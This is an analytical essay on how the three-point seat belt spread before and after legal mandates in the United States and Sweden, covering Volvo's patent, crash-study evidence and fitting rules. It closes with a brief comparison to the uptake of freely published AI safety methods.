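# How seat belts spread before and after legal mandates, and what this suggests about free AI safety methods

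## The three-point belt, Volvo's patent and the question

Nearly all cars now have the three-point seat belt, a single belt that holds both the hips and the chest and fastens at one low buckle beside the seat. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish car maker Volvo, designed the version that became standard, and Volvo began putting it in its cars in 1959. Volvo patented the design and says it let every other car maker use it for free.

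The three-point belt then spread slowly in the United States, where the usual belt was the lap belt, which crosses only the hips. The federal occupant protection standard, FMVSS 208, came into force on 1 January 1968 and brought in shoulder belts, but makers could meet it with a separate shoulder strap that had its own buckle. American makers fitted the three-point belt across their car ranges only when a rule required it from September 1973. Even then, most Americans did not wear it. The first state law requiring people to wear seat belts, New York's, took effect in December 1984, 25 years after Volvo first fitted the three-point belt.

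One explanation for the American delay is that no law required belts, but this doesn't easily account for Sweden, where belts spread quickly before they were required. The United States had no federal equipment mandate, a rule that makers must fit a device, until 1968, and no state had a wearing law, a rule that occupants must fasten their belts, until 1984. In Sweden, more than three-quarters of new cars had belts of some kind as early as 1961, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA), yet the law did not require front belts until about 1969.

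### How the belt works

In a crash, the car stops and the people in it keep moving until something stops them too. The shorter their stopping distance, the larger the force on them. For a body of mass *m* that slows evenly from speed *v* over a distance *d*, the average force is *mv*²/2*d*. If a 75 kg person stops from 50 km/h over half a metre, as the front of the car crumples and the belt stretches, the average force is about 14,500 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 tonnes. Without a belt, the same person hits the steering wheel or windscreen and stops over perhaps five centimetres, so the force is ten times as large.

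With forces of that size, it matters a great deal where the belt bears on the body. Bohlin named the rib cage and the pelvis as the parts that can take a high load in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (1977), a review he presented at a conference in Melbourne. The lap strap should lie below the iliac crests, the upper rims of the hip bones. The bone then keeps the strap in the fold between thigh and trunk, if the strap runs down to the floor steeply enough. If the strap rides over the crests, it presses into the belly and loads the soft organs and the lower spine. Engineers call this submarining, because the body slides forward under the strap.

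The chest takes the rest of the load through the diagonal strap and is sometimes injured by it. Volvo and L. M. Patrick of Wayne State University compared real accidents with staged collisions and found that broken ribs and breastbones were the most common injury among belted occupants. They estimated that half of those occupants would be seriously injured in a crash equivalent to hitting a barrier at 45 miles an hour, with 1,930 pounds of load on the upper part of the shoulder strap.

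The lap strap stays on the pelvis only if its inner end stays in place, and Bohlin's belt differs from its rivals in how it holds that end. Its two straps meet at a single point beside the seat, below the hip joint, and the buckle fixes that point directly to the car's structure. Seen from the front, the straps form a V with its tip near the floor. Many other makers put the junction and the buckle at the end of a short extra strap, which turns the V into a Y. When the wearer's chest pushes into the diagonal strap of a Y belt, that strap can pull the junction upward and drag the lap strap off the pelvis. The wearer can also move the buckle of a Y belt higher, which feels more comfortable but is more dangerous.

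Bohlin's *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (1981) attributes all the abdominal injuries that researchers had reported among wearers of three-point belts to the Y shape. It cites an estimate that Volvo had investigated some 50,000 accidents with its cars, about half of them with belts in use, and had found hardly any such injuries. Bohlin had a product to defend, and Volvo collected and judged those cases itself. But the mechanical argument doesn't depend on the count, and Swedish regulators accepted it. Rules issued in July 1966 forbade straps that change position under load, which in practice removed the Y belt from the Swedish market.

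The low, fixed buckle also made the belt easy to fasten with one hand. In the first version, the webbing ran through a hoop on a metal plate. Two pegs on the plate fitted into two holes in the floor mounting, and a lever locked them there. Because the webbing could slide through the hoop, one adjuster served both straps. Bohlin put ease and comfort first among his design goals because he thought a belt without them was pointless, but he later admitted that the first adjuster was not too easy to use.

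### Why Volvo replaced its first belt

Volvo had sold a diagonal two-point belt since 1957, and in 1958 made it standard in the front seats of its sports models. The belt ran across the chest from above the shoulder to a low point on the other side of the seat. In 1977 Bohlin called it a rather good belt but not good enough. It failed mainly in accidents where a door burst open and the occupant was thrown out while still wearing the belt. In 1981 he named submarining, or sliding forward under the belt, as the other fault. Both faults arose because nothing held the hips.

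Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a release for the belt's fiftieth anniversary, gave a different reason, which was that a buckle at rib height injured the organs behind it. The release also mentions that a relative of Gunnar Engellau, then Volvo's president, had died in a crash partly because of the shortcomings of a two-point belt. These reasons can all be true, but Bohlin's deserve more weight because he wrote much earlier and worked from the accident files.

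Even his chronology looks slightly too neat. Volvo began its accident investigations in 1958. Its diagonal belt received official Swedish approval that August, and on 29 August Bohlin filed in Sweden for a patent on the belt that would replace it. That left little time to gather evidence from the road. Perhaps a handful of bad crashes was enough, or perhaps Bohlin, who had designed ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab before joining Volvo, knew from the start that a belt had to hold the hips.

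### The patents before Bohlin's

Few elements of Bohlin's belt were new, as he acknowledged. He opened his 1977 review with the Frenchman Gustave-Désiré Leveau, who obtained a patent in May 1903 for a restraint with straps for both the lap and the upper body. DPMA describes it as a four-point belt.

The nearest American forerunner was Roger Griswold's belt, for which he filed a patent application in February 1951. He received US patent 2,710,649, "Combination Shoulder and Lap Safety Belts", in June 1955 (Suiter Swantz IP, *Patent of the day combination shoulder and lap safety belt seat belt*). The NZ Herald credits the design jointly to Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, an American crash-injury researcher, and notes that, unlike Volvo's belt, it had the buckle in the middle. Volvo also classes the Griswold belt as Y-shaped.

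Swedish work on car belts began outside the car industry. In the early 1950s Vattenfall, the state power company, noticed that its staff were getting hurt on the road and asked its vehicle suppliers for belts. According to Vattenfall's company history, the suppliers showed little interest because they thought a belt would frighten motorists by suggesting that driving was dangerous. So two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, developed one themselves. They dropped cars with dummies inside from a crane, and arrived at the diagonal belt that was the common type in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s. Vattenfall began fitting belts in its own vehicles in 1956. Its medical adviser, the surgeon Stig Lindgren, knew Engellau and put the idea to him.

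There is some rivalry over how much credit Vattenfall deserves for the three-point belt. The company maintains that Volvo's 1959 belt rested on its research. Andréasson and Bäckström (2000) write in *The seat belt*, a history that Vattenfall published, that the engineers' work included a belt that joined a lap strap to the diagonal one, and that Vattenfall handed further development to industry in 1959. Bohlin credited Odelgard and Weman with laying the basis for later Swedish belts. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* similarly concedes that someone presented a prototype to Volvo in the 1950s and that Bohlin perfected it.

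Popular accounts leave out a competing patent. The Swedish firm Bröderna Ottosson, in the town of Klippan, applied for a patent on a three-point belt in 1957, a year before Bohlin, and obtained it in 1961. Bohlin described the design as a Y belt. According to *19. Why not to wear a seatbelt?*, a page of Autoliv's company history, a rival belt maker called Lindblads Autoservice, which later became Autoliv, got the patent struck down in 1965 by showing that Saab's rally cars had used three-point belts before Ottosson applied. So for four years a Swedish maker of three-point belts might have faced a claim from Ottosson, even if Volvo had let it use Bohlin's design.

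Bohlin applied for his American patent, *Safety belt*, on 17 August 1959 and received it on 10 July 1962, with Volvo as the owner. The patent addressed a fault in the combined lap and chest belts of the day, which passed much of the load from the chest to the back of the seat. Under that load, even a rigid seat back bent forward or the whole seat tore loose, and the straps also pressed down on the spine. Bohlin fixed all three mounting points to the car itself, one behind the shoulder and one on the floor at each side of the seat. The straps ran between them as one continuous sling, whose lower corner could be detached from the floor.

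Volvo's patent was narrow. The American patent office had Griswold's patent and five other belt and harness patents on file when it granted Bohlin his two claims. Those claims covered an arrangement of straps and anchors, not the general idea of holding a motorist by the hips and chest, so a company that disliked Volvo's terms could have considered the Y belt or two separate straps.

### Did Volvo give the patent away?

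Volvo says that it gave the patent away, and its statements are consistent, but they were made well after the event. In its anniversary release, Volvo Cars wrote that it "immediately" opened the patent to all car makers. Volvo Group describes the belt as a gift to the industry, without payment or claims. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile from an American programme on invention, dates the decision to around 1963, by which time all Volvos had front belts. Both accounts could be right, since there was no American patent to waive before July 1962, but that is a guess.

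None of these accounts cites a licence, an announcement or a newspaper report from the years in question. The American fact-checking site Truth or Fiction examined the story in 2021 and called Volvo's part in it well documented, but the oldest source it quotes for the waiver is the 2009 anniversary release. Most of its other sources are motoring articles that repeat one another, which adds no evidence. A document may well exist in Volvo's archive or in the Swedish press of the time.

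Bohlin's 1977 review does not mention a waiver, though it covers the belt's origin, improvement, crash record and spread to other makes. On the spread, he wrote only that many manufacturers had adopted some of Volvo's features, "partly due to regulations". This omission is only weak evidence against a waiver, because he was addressing specialists in accidents and medicine, who had no particular reason to care about licence fees.

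The histories name no company that paid Volvo for the design or that Volvo sued. This is indirect evidence that Volvo waived its rights, but one would also expect it if hardly anyone copied the belt, and for several years hardly anyone did. Bohlin recalled in 1981 that until the mid-1960s the three-point belt appeared almost only in Volvo cars, even in Sweden, where the diagonal belt led the market. The Klippan firm switched to Volvo's design in 1964. According to Bohlin, other firms made Y belts because they were simpler to install and market. Fear of Volvo's patent would have been another reason to make them, though a Volvo engineer might not have dwelt on it. Ignorance of the design is a poor explanation, at least for Ford by the middle of the decade, because the examiner cited Bohlin's patent against Ford's application for a safety harness patent, which was granted in February 1966.

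Volvo probably never charged for the use of its three-point belt, but we don't know when it told its competitors so, or in what terms. A patent owner can sign a licence with each user, make a public promise, or quietly refrain from suing. A car maker about to redesign its bodies and order belts by the million would value the last of these least, because the owner could change its mind at any time before the patent expired, which for an American patent of 1962 meant 1979. Autoliv's *10. Seatbelts Development* records that Vattenfall took the ordinary route with its diagonal belt and licensed Lindblads Autoservice to manufacture it.

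Several popular claims about Volvo's belt appear to be embellishments. TurnBackHoax's *[SALAH] Volvo (Penemu Seat Belt) Tidak Patenkan Hasil Penemuannya* (2024), an Indonesian fact-check, rates as false the claim that Volvo never patented the belt. Truth or Fiction traced the much-shared line that the belt "had more value as a free life saving tool" to a British car dealer's article, not to a Volvo executive in 1959. The car site Jalopnik was already citing that article, Arnold Clark's *Why Volvo gave away the patent for their most important invention* (2024), in 2013. If the NZ Herald is right that Saab fitted a two-point belt as standard in 1958, Volvo's release is wrong to say that Volvo was the first to fit any belt as standard.

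The most misleading embellishment is about how quickly the belt spread. Volvo Cars writes in *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* that after the gift the belt was "very soon" in virtually every car in the world. But Volvo at first fitted it only in Sweden and a few other markets, and brought it to the United States in 1963. An American maker could hardly have studied it on local roads in 1959, so a fair measure of the American delay starts a few years after that and still comes to about ten years.

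### Available, fitted, worn

A free design here means one that others may use without paying a licence fee. A maker still has to buy webbing and buckles, build strong anchor points into the body of the car, and sell the result to people who may not want it. A 1978 report sponsored by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, listed the obstacles to belts in 1955: poor design, high cost, installation problems, and no effort to sell belts or inform the public. Volvo could help with the first by sharing a better design, but it could do little about the rest, and its own customers were sceptical of the new belt.

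The popular story runs together three events that happened at different times and depended on different people. An inventor or patent owner makes a design available. A manufacturer fits it. The person in the seat wears it, on each trip, or doesn't. Bohlin made part of this point in 1977, when he described the total efficiency of a restraint as the product of how often people use it and how well it protects them when they do. With fitting added, the share of deaths that belts prevent is roughly

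*share of cars fitted × share of their occupants who wear the belt × reduction in risk for a wearer*

if wearers and non-wearers have similar crashes. Volvo's cars in Sweden show what a low middle term does. The belt was standard in their front seats, so the first term was 1, and NHTSA's estimate of the protection, which Lemelson-MIT quotes, is at least 45 per cent. But in 1965 and 1966 only 25 to 30 per cent of the people in those seats wore it, by Bohlin's figures. The product is about 11 to 14 per cent, less than a third of what the belt could have done.

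Swedish makers and owners took up belts quickly without an equipment mandate, so a mandate is not always necessary to get belts fitted. But most of those belts were diagonal, so Sweden is much weaker evidence about the free three-point design. Quick fitting also did not lead to general wearing, even in Volvo's cars.

### The same question about AI

AI researchers publish many methods that anyone may use. An AI safety method is a technique, tool or practice meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as a way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a test of whether it deceives its users, or a filter on its answers. Frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that build the most capable AI models, make the choices that matter most. For them, a published method is often a free design in the same sense as Volvo's belt. It carries no licence fee, but using it may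 take computing power and staff time, delay a release, or make the model worse at the work customers pay for. These sacrifices are called the safety tax, or alignment tax.

Would frontier developers leave such methods unused unless someone required them? The stages of seat belt adoption apply fairly well to AI. A method can be published for years before a developer builds it into a model, and whoever runs the model may later switch it off. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A driver who leaves the belt undone mostly endangers himself, whereas a developer that skips a safety method may endanger people who never chose to use its product, and this difference affects how far the lessons from cars apply.

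## What crash studies showed about belts, and when

In an anniversary account, Volvo writes that the three-point belt spread slowly because most customers and the rest of the car industry took years to realise how well it saved lives, and that Volvo's study of 28,000 accidents "convinced the world" in 1967. If Volvo is right, the American delay was due more to a lack of evidence than to a lack of mandates. The dates and quality of the crash studies give this explanation only a little support.

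### The evidence by 1960

The first large body of data on car injuries came from a project at Cornell University, whose researchers had police and doctors fill in forms after crashes. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for NHTSA, they reported in December 1954 that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Many motorists believed instead that people who were "thrown clear" were lucky. In later Cornell data, 12.1 per cent of ejected occupants died, compared with 2.5 per cent of those who stayed in the car (Garrett, *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles*, 1962). Part of that gap exists because violent crashes eject more people. Still, a lap belt keeps its wearer in the car, so there was good reason to expect belts to save lives before anyone had counted many belted survivors.

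Early evidence on seat belts was limited partly because so few people had them. In 1955 Ford compared 81 cars that had belts with 81 that did not, matched by make, weight, speed and type of accident, and found about 60 per cent less injury with belts. In 1960 researchers from Cornell and California, using data on 54,000 vehicles in accidents, put the reduction in major and fatal injuries at about 35 per cent. They attributed perhaps two-thirds of it to the prevention of ejection. Only about 3 per cent of the vehicles had belts, and only a third of the people who could have worn one did. If each of those vehicles had two belts, that left about a thousand wearers to study.

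According to a 2015 NHTSA review of car safety technology, early researchers estimated that lap belts reduced deaths or serious injuries by 35 to 78 per cent. They had usually just compared the injury rates of belted and unbelted people in crashes.

### Why the early estimates ran high

People who chose to wear belts tended to be more careful drivers. NHTSA found that in fatal crashes, police recorded belt use less often for drivers who had been speeding or drinking, or who had crashed before. Careful drivers tend to have milder crashes, so they would get hurt less often even if belts did nothing.

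The other problem was that records of who wore a belt were unreliable. After a minor crash, the driver has usually left the seat by the time the police arrive, so the officer has to take the driver's word. Suppose 1,000 people crash and 100 of them are wearing belts. Five of the wearers and 90 of the 900 non-wearers are hurt, so the belt has halved the risk, from 10 per cent to 5. If 100 of the unhurt non-wearers say they wore belts, the records will show 5 injuries among 200 supposed wearers (2.5 per cent) and 90 among the other 800 people (11.25 per cent). Belts will then seem to prevent 78 per cent of injuries. Because there are so few real wearers, false answers from only one in eight unhurt non-wearers are enough to cause this error.

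Electronic recorders in newer cars have confirmed that this happens. *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases* (Kahane, 2018) compared the crash records of 7,786 vehicles with data from their recorders. Police had recorded too many drivers as belted, especially drivers with minor injuries or none. Those crashes date from 2002 to 2015, when driving unbelted was illegal in most states and drivers had a reason to lie about it. The error was probably smaller in 1960, before those laws existed.

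### Volvo's 28,000 accidents

For several years the case for the three-point belt rested mainly on tests, such as the barrier crashes and sled runs in Bohlin (1964), *Studies of Three-Point Restraint Harness Systems in Full-Scale Barrier Crashes*. Bohlin (1967), *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, was Volvo's first report on how well the belt worked on the road. It covered 37,511 front-seat occupants, mostly in two car models. Almost all the cars had belts, but on average people used only 26 per cent of them. Bohlin therefore had thousands of both wearers and non-wearers in much the same cars, which the Californian researchers had lacked. Unbelted people died at all speeds, but no wearer died in an accident below 60 miles an hour.

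Bohlin found that belts reduced injuries by an average of 40 to 90 per cent, depending on the speed and the type of injury, according to *Value of Belts* (1968) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. The study's abstract has 0 instead of 40, which looks like a misprint because Bohlin later summarised the result as about 50 per cent at higher speeds and more at lower ones. The newspaper also reported that belt wearers made up 3 of the 51 dead, and 360 of the 2,445 people killed or injured. If 26 per cent of the people at risk wore belts, belts cut all casualties by about half and deaths by about 82 per cent.

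The figure for deaths makes the belt look better than it was. If the belt prevents 45 per cent of deaths, as NHTSA now estimates, and wearers crashed in the same way as everyone else, about nine of them should have died. Luck could explain part of the difference, and the caution of people who chose to wear belts probably explains more. Volvo also had an interest in the result. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973) explains that the company found its cases when owners brought damaged cars to its dealers for repair under guarantee. It relied on what those owners said in interviews. But these biases are unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

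The study may have influenced governments. Bohlin wrote in 1977 that, as far as he understood, it had played a "decisive role" twice: in 1967, when the United States was deciding whether to keep the shoulder belt in FMVSS 208, and in 1969 and 1970, when Australian governments were deciding on wearing laws. He was judging the influence of his own work from a distance, and an American or Australian official would be a better source. The American part of his claim at least fits the dates. The government published the rule in February 1967 and it took effect the following January, which left time to drop the shoulder belt.

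### Better samples, and a dispute about which belt

NHTSA tackled both biases in 1974 and 1975. It sent trained teams to five parts of the country to investigate crashes in which a car had to be towed, and they collected data on 21,000 front-seat occupants. To decide who had worn a belt, the teams examined the car and the injuries as well as interviewing people and reading the police report. *A Statistical Analysis of Seat Belt Effectiveness in 1973-1975 Model Cars* (Reinfurt, Silva and Seila, 1976) covers the 15,818 occupants with complete records and adjusts for the type of crash, the damage to the car, its weight and the occupant's age.

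Before the adjustment, lap belts appeared to prevent 39 per cent of moderate or worse injuries, and afterwards 31 per cent. For lap and shoulder belts together, the estimate fell from 61 to 57 per cent. Adjusting for damage to the car made the most difference, as one would expect if belt wearers had milder crashes. The bias was much smaller than the effect of the belts.

The sample was too small to settle how many deaths belts prevent, as only 86 occupants died, 4 of them in lap belts and 12 in lap and shoulder belts. Taken at face value, the death rates suggested that a lap belt alone was safer than a lap and shoulder belt. Other estimates varied. Robertson (1976), in *Estimates of motor vehicle seat belt effectiveness and use*, traced a well-publicised claim of 70 to 80 per cent to studies with a systematic error, and found a reduction of 50 per cent in data from three states. NHTSA at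 first thought the figure for lap and shoulder belts might be close to 60 per cent. In 1984 it lowered its estimate to between 40 and 50 per cent, partly because a review of 781 deaths of unbelted people suggested that a belt would have made little difference in nearly half.

Some of the disagreement was about what to count as an injury. Bohlin reported on about 5,000 Volvo accidents from 1974 to 1976, in which belted front-seat occupants had 24 per cent fewer injuries of all kinds but 68 per cent fewer serious ones. (The rates he printed for serious injuries, 1.5 and 3.6 per cent, would give 58 per cent. The 1.5 is probably an error, because the rates in his comparison of belt types agree with 68.) Both opponents and supporters of belts could have quoted a figure from his report. The reductions differ because a belt turns many serious injuries into slight ones and also causes some bruises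 and cracked ribs.

By then the debate was about which type of belt to use. In December 1974 the Dutch transport ministry, expecting international proposals to discourage or ban lap belts, asked the road safety institute SWOV to compare them with three-point belts. The Netherlands was a good place to do this because lap, diagonal and three-point belts were all common there. SWOV's *Lap belts and three-point belts* (1975) covered about 22,000 drivers in accidents between 1968 and 1971, along with their front-seat passengers. People wearing belts clearly fared better than people without them. Severe or worse injuries occurred in 20 of 440 lap-belt wearers and 25 of 620 three-point wearers, and SWOV concluded that any difference between the two belts was very small.

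That conclusion was too strong. SWOV could rule out only a difference of 3 percentage points or more, and the two injury rates were 4.5 and 4 per cent. With a sample of that size, SWOV could easily have missed it if three-point belts halved the risk of severe injury compared with lap belts. Bohlin's objection, that many of the Dutch three-point belts were probably poorly designed, is plausible given what he knew of Y belts, but the small sample is the more serious weakness.

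### Comparing two people in the same car

In 1986 Leonard Evans published double-pair comparison, a method that finally gave good estimates of belts' effect on deaths. It uses cars that carried a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died, and judges how severe the crash was by what happened to the passenger. NHTSA applied the method to lap belts, using American deaths from 1975 to 1985 in cars built before the three-point belt became compulsory.

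| Driver | Passenger | Drivers killed | Passengers killed | Drivers killed per passenger killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belt | No belt | 18,990 | 20,707 | 0.917 |
| Lap belt | No belt | 177 | 274 | 0.646 |

The passengers in both rows wore no belt. If belted drivers had died less often only because their crashes were milder, fewer of their passengers would have died too, and the ratio of driver to passenger deaths would have stayed at about 0.917. It fell to 0.646, so the belt cut the driver's risk of death by 30 per cent (1 − 0.646/0.917).

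Suppose an unbelted passenger's risk of death in a crash of severity *s* is *p*(*s*), an unbelted driver's risk is *k* times that, and a belt multiplies the driver's risk by *r*. The ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths is then *k* when the driver is unbelted and *rk* when the driver is belted, whatever the mix of crashes. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives *r*, with no need to know how severe the crashes were. This works only if *k* is about the same in mild and severe crashes.

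The second row contains only 177 and 274 deaths, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 15 to 42 per cent. NHTSA therefore made three more comparisons. One found a 35 per cent reduction for drivers, using belted passengers as the comparison group. The other two found reductions of 20 and 13 per cent for passengers, using drivers as the comparison group. The combined estimate for front-seat lap belts was 27 per cent.

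NHTSA applied the same method to three-point belts, using deaths from 1977 to 1985 in newer cars, and estimated that they prevent 47.8 per cent of deaths. Its standing estimate for cars is 45 per cent. The risk of death is therefore 55 per cent of the unbelted risk with a three-point belt and 73 per cent with a lap belt, so switching from a lap belt to a three-point belt prevents about a quarter of the remaining deaths. The advantage is large both in rollovers, where three-point belts prevent 74 per cent of deaths and lap belts 43 per cent, and in frontal crashes, where the figures are 50 and 22 per cent.

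Double-pair comparison still depends on survivors reporting their belt use truthfully. In 1986, when many states had laws requiring belt use, the apparent benefit jumped to more than 60 per cent and stayed there, because survivors now had a reason to claim they had been belted. NHTSA therefore bases its main estimate on deaths up to 1985.

### What makers and lawmakers could have believed

In 1955 some American car makers said the evidence did not yet justify belts. A committee of the industry's trade association, chaired by Howard Gandelot of General Motors, concluded that it would be "unethical" to recommend belts until someone knew whether they protected people or injured them. Asked whether belts were any good, Gandelot said, "Nobody knows." As evidence of harm he cited tests at Ohio State University, in which researchers dropped drugged dogs in a cage, strapped in by window-washers'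 belts across their stomachs. Ronan writes that Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's findings and that the association never published them.

By 1960 Gandelot's position was hard to defend. A carmaker could reasonably have believed that a lap belt prevented about a third of serious injuries, with a wide margin of error. It had far less evidence about the three-point belt, which had been tested but had no published road statistics. Swedish carmakers and buyers were no better informed, yet more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had belts by 1961. Doubt about the evidence can't explain why the two countries differed so much.

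After Bohlin's 1967 study, carmakers had little reason to doubt that three-point belts saved the people who wore them. An engineer in Detroit could reasonably have asked whether results from two Swedish models would hold in heavier American cars. He could also have asked whether three-point belts were worth the trouble, since a British report of the time, which Press called authoritative, found little difference between them and simpler diagonal belts. These doubts may explain some of the makers' reluctance to adopt Volvo's design, but not a reluctance to fit belts at all.

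In 1975, experts would have told a state legislator that belts cut a wearer's risk of death by half or more. That estimate was slightly too high, which, if anything, should have made a law requiring belt use more attractive. No such law took effect in any American state for another nine years.

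## How belts got into new cars, 1956 to 1974

American makers put lap belts in the front of nearly every new car about three years before a federal rule required them. They switched to three-point belts only when the federal rule stopped them from using two separate straps. In Sweden, most new cars had belts of some kind at least seven years before the law required any. So mandates explain some of these changes much better than others.

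The table lists the main steps in order. The American dates come mostly from *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) and the Swedish ones from Bohlin's 1981 review. An American model year begins in the autumn of the previous calendar year.

| Year | Country and maker | Belts in the front seats | Type | Did a law already require them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | US: Nash | Installed in 40,000 cars | Lap | No |
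| 1956 | US: Ford, Chrysler | Optional on some models | Lap | No |
| 1958 | Sweden: Volvo | Standard in sports models | Diagonal | No |
| 1959 | Sweden: Volvo | Standard | Three-point | No |
| 1961 | Sweden: all makes | In over three-quarters of new cars | Three-point in Volvos, mostly diagonal in others | No |
| 1963 | US: Volvo | Standard | Three-point | No |
| 1964–65 | US: American makers | Standard | Lap | In some states |
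| 1965 | Sweden: Swedish makers | In 90% of new cars | Three-point in Volvos | No |
| 1967 | Britain: all makes | Standard | Three-point | Yes |
| 1968 | US: Volkswagen, apparently also Audi, BMW and Mercedes | Standard | Three-point | Most cars needed a shoulder belt, but it could be separate |
| 1968 | US: American makers, apparently also Japanese ones | Standard | Separate lap and shoulder belts | Yes, in most cars |
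| 1969 | Sweden: all makes | Standard | Three-point | Yes |
| September 1973 | US: all makes | Standard | Three-point | Yes |
| 1974 | Germany: all makes | Standard | Belts of some kind | Yes |

### What American law required

In 1961 Wisconsin required lap belts at the two outer front seats of every new car sold in the state. New York required only anchorages, strong points in the car's body where an owner could bolt on belts bought separately. By 1964 about half the states had one or the other kind of law. American carmakers phased in lap belts for the front seats during the same years and finished by model year 1964 or 1965.

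In September 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. The government proposed FMVSS 208 that December and finalized it two months later.

The US rule of 1968 required a lap belt at every seat. It required a shoulder belt only at the outer front seats, and only if a dummy wearing just a lap belt could touch the windshield header, the part of the roof frame above the glass. It did not require three-point belts, although popular accounts often say it did. Most new cars got shoulder belts, but American makers all used a separate shoulder strap, which the rule allowed, and Japanese makers apparently did too. Volkswagen chose the three-point belt, and Audi, BMW and Mercedes apparently did the same.

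This counts against the idea that a free design will spread once a law creates a need for it. In 1968 American carmakers needed a way to restrain the chest. Volvo's belt did that, had been on the road for nine years and probably carried no licence fee. The American makers added a strap instead, perhaps because that was the smallest change to a car that already had lap belts.

The extra shoulder strap met the rule but protected few people, because only 15 to 25 per cent of those who fastened the lap belt also fastened the strap. NHTSA therefore tightened the rule twice. From 1 January 1972, every car needed front shoulder belts, regardless of what the test dummy could reach, as well as retractors and a warning sound for unfastened lap belts. The lap and shoulder belts could be separate until 1 September 1973, when they had to form a single three-point belt and an interlock had to stop the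 car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Both versions of the rule let makers fit automatic protection, such as air bags, instead.

Kahane reports that 0.65 per cent of new cars had three-point belts in model year 1967, all of them Volvos, and 100 per cent had them in 1974. His figure of 26 to 28 per cent for 1969 to 1973 looks too high, because he lists only five makes with three-point belts in those years, all imported, and their combined market share was much smaller. He may have included some cars with separate straps.

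### Sweden's belts came without a fitting law

No Swedish law required belts in new cars in 1961. The first such requirement in Bohlin's list of Swedish regulations applied to the front seats of 1969 models. A source from the time agrees with him. In April 1961 New Zealand's commissioner of transport reported that about half of all Swedish cars had belts and that Sweden had not needed compulsion to get there, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Campaign For Safety Belts In Cars?*

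The estimates for later years are consistent with this. Sweden's National Road Board thought in 1962 that more than 60 per cent of all cars had front belts. At the end of 1965 the Press reported, in *Sweden's Road Accident Rate Falling*, that 70 per cent of cars on Swedish roads had belts, and that factories had put two front belts in 90 per cent of that year's Swedish-made cars. None of these figures comes with an explanation of how it was obtained, and neither does DPMA's figure of three-quarters of new cars in 1961. The New Zealand commissioner was certainly too trusting when he reported that 80 per cent of people in cars with belts wore them, since Bohlin found a far lower share in Volvos a few years later. But it would be odd for several people to overstate the share of cars with belts by a similar amount over five years, and even half the reported level would have been far ahead of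 the United States.

Sweden's early lead came from buyers as well as makers, since owners must have installed many of these belts in cars they already had. The authorities approved the first belts in August 1958. Even if one in eight cars on the road was new each year, and every new car had belts, fewer than 40 per cent of cars would have had them by early 1961. Volvo had made it easier for owners to add belts by building anchor points into its cars from 1957, whereas American makers did not make front anchorages standard until 1962.

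Official approval was probably one reason so many Swedes wanted belts. In the spring of 1958 engineers ran full-scale barrier crashes at Jordbro, and in April the National Road Board issued rules for testing belts. In the test, a 132-pound dummy with a wooden head, chest and pelvis was belted into a bucket seat on a cart. A falling weight pulled the cart up to 25 miles an hour, the cart stopped within three inches, and a camera recorded how well the belt restrained the dummy. The cart's average deceleration was more than 80 times gravity, much harsher than in a real crash, where the front of the car crumples.

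Approval was voluntary, and unapproved belts could still be sold, but buyers who knew nothing about webbing or buckles could now tell which belts had passed a hard test. The first four to pass were two diagonal belts, one of them Volvo's, and two harnesses with double shoulder straps. Lap belts, the kind Ford and Chrysler were selling, could not get approval. Bohlin thought the scheme drove poor designs off the market and was an important reason Swedes took up belts. He was not impartial, but what happened in America, which had no such scheme, supports his view.

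In 1956 the American magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt, and 26 of them failed. Buckles broke, stitching tore and webbing slipped. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard sold as options, according to Ronan. The American Standards Association had begun work on a standard in November 1954, but the car makers' trade association, which General Motors dominated, called this premature, and the project lapsed. The Society of Automotive Engineers published recommendations in November 1955, but these evidently did not keep bad belts out of the shops.

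Large fleet buyers mattered in Sweden mainly because one of them, Vattenfall, developed a belt. Its tested design and its link to Volvo's president mattered more than its orders. It had only about 1,500 company vehicles, and its staff travelled in some 15,000 vehicles in all, in a country with more than a million cars. In the United States, the Forest Service installed belts in cars and some trucks as early as 1954. A medical board advised the Defense Department in 1955 to install them in all its ground vehicles, but neither agency provided carmakers with a belt they could sell.

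The third influence was public demonstration. Swedish newspapers, television and motoring organisations promoted belts, sometimes with live tests. Volvo hired a racing driver, Orvar Aspholm, to roll cars at up to 49 miles an hour in front of crowds and climb out unhurt (Volvo Cars, *A Million Lives Saved Since Volvo Invented the Three-Point Safety Belt*, 2009). Volvo fitted the new belt as standard, so its sceptical customers got it too.

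That may have mattered more than the shows. Volvo was apparently Sweden's best-selling make, so its decision put belts in a large share of new cars, whether or not buyers wanted them. Bohlin noted that it also put pressure on competitors. Approval, publicity and Volvo's decision all came within about two years, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The state clearly played a part, though, because even without an equipment mandate, a Swedish public authority tested belts and told people which ones worked.

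### Ford tries to sell safety

The closest American counterpart to Volvo's decision was Ford's campaign for its 1956 models, which went on sale in September 1955. Robert McNamara, who ran the company's Ford Division, believed the crash research and warned his colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not act. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel with a deeply recessed hub were standard, while belts and padding were optional. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 per cent, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to advertise safety.

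Selling safety did not increase car sales, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a catalogue entry from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan.

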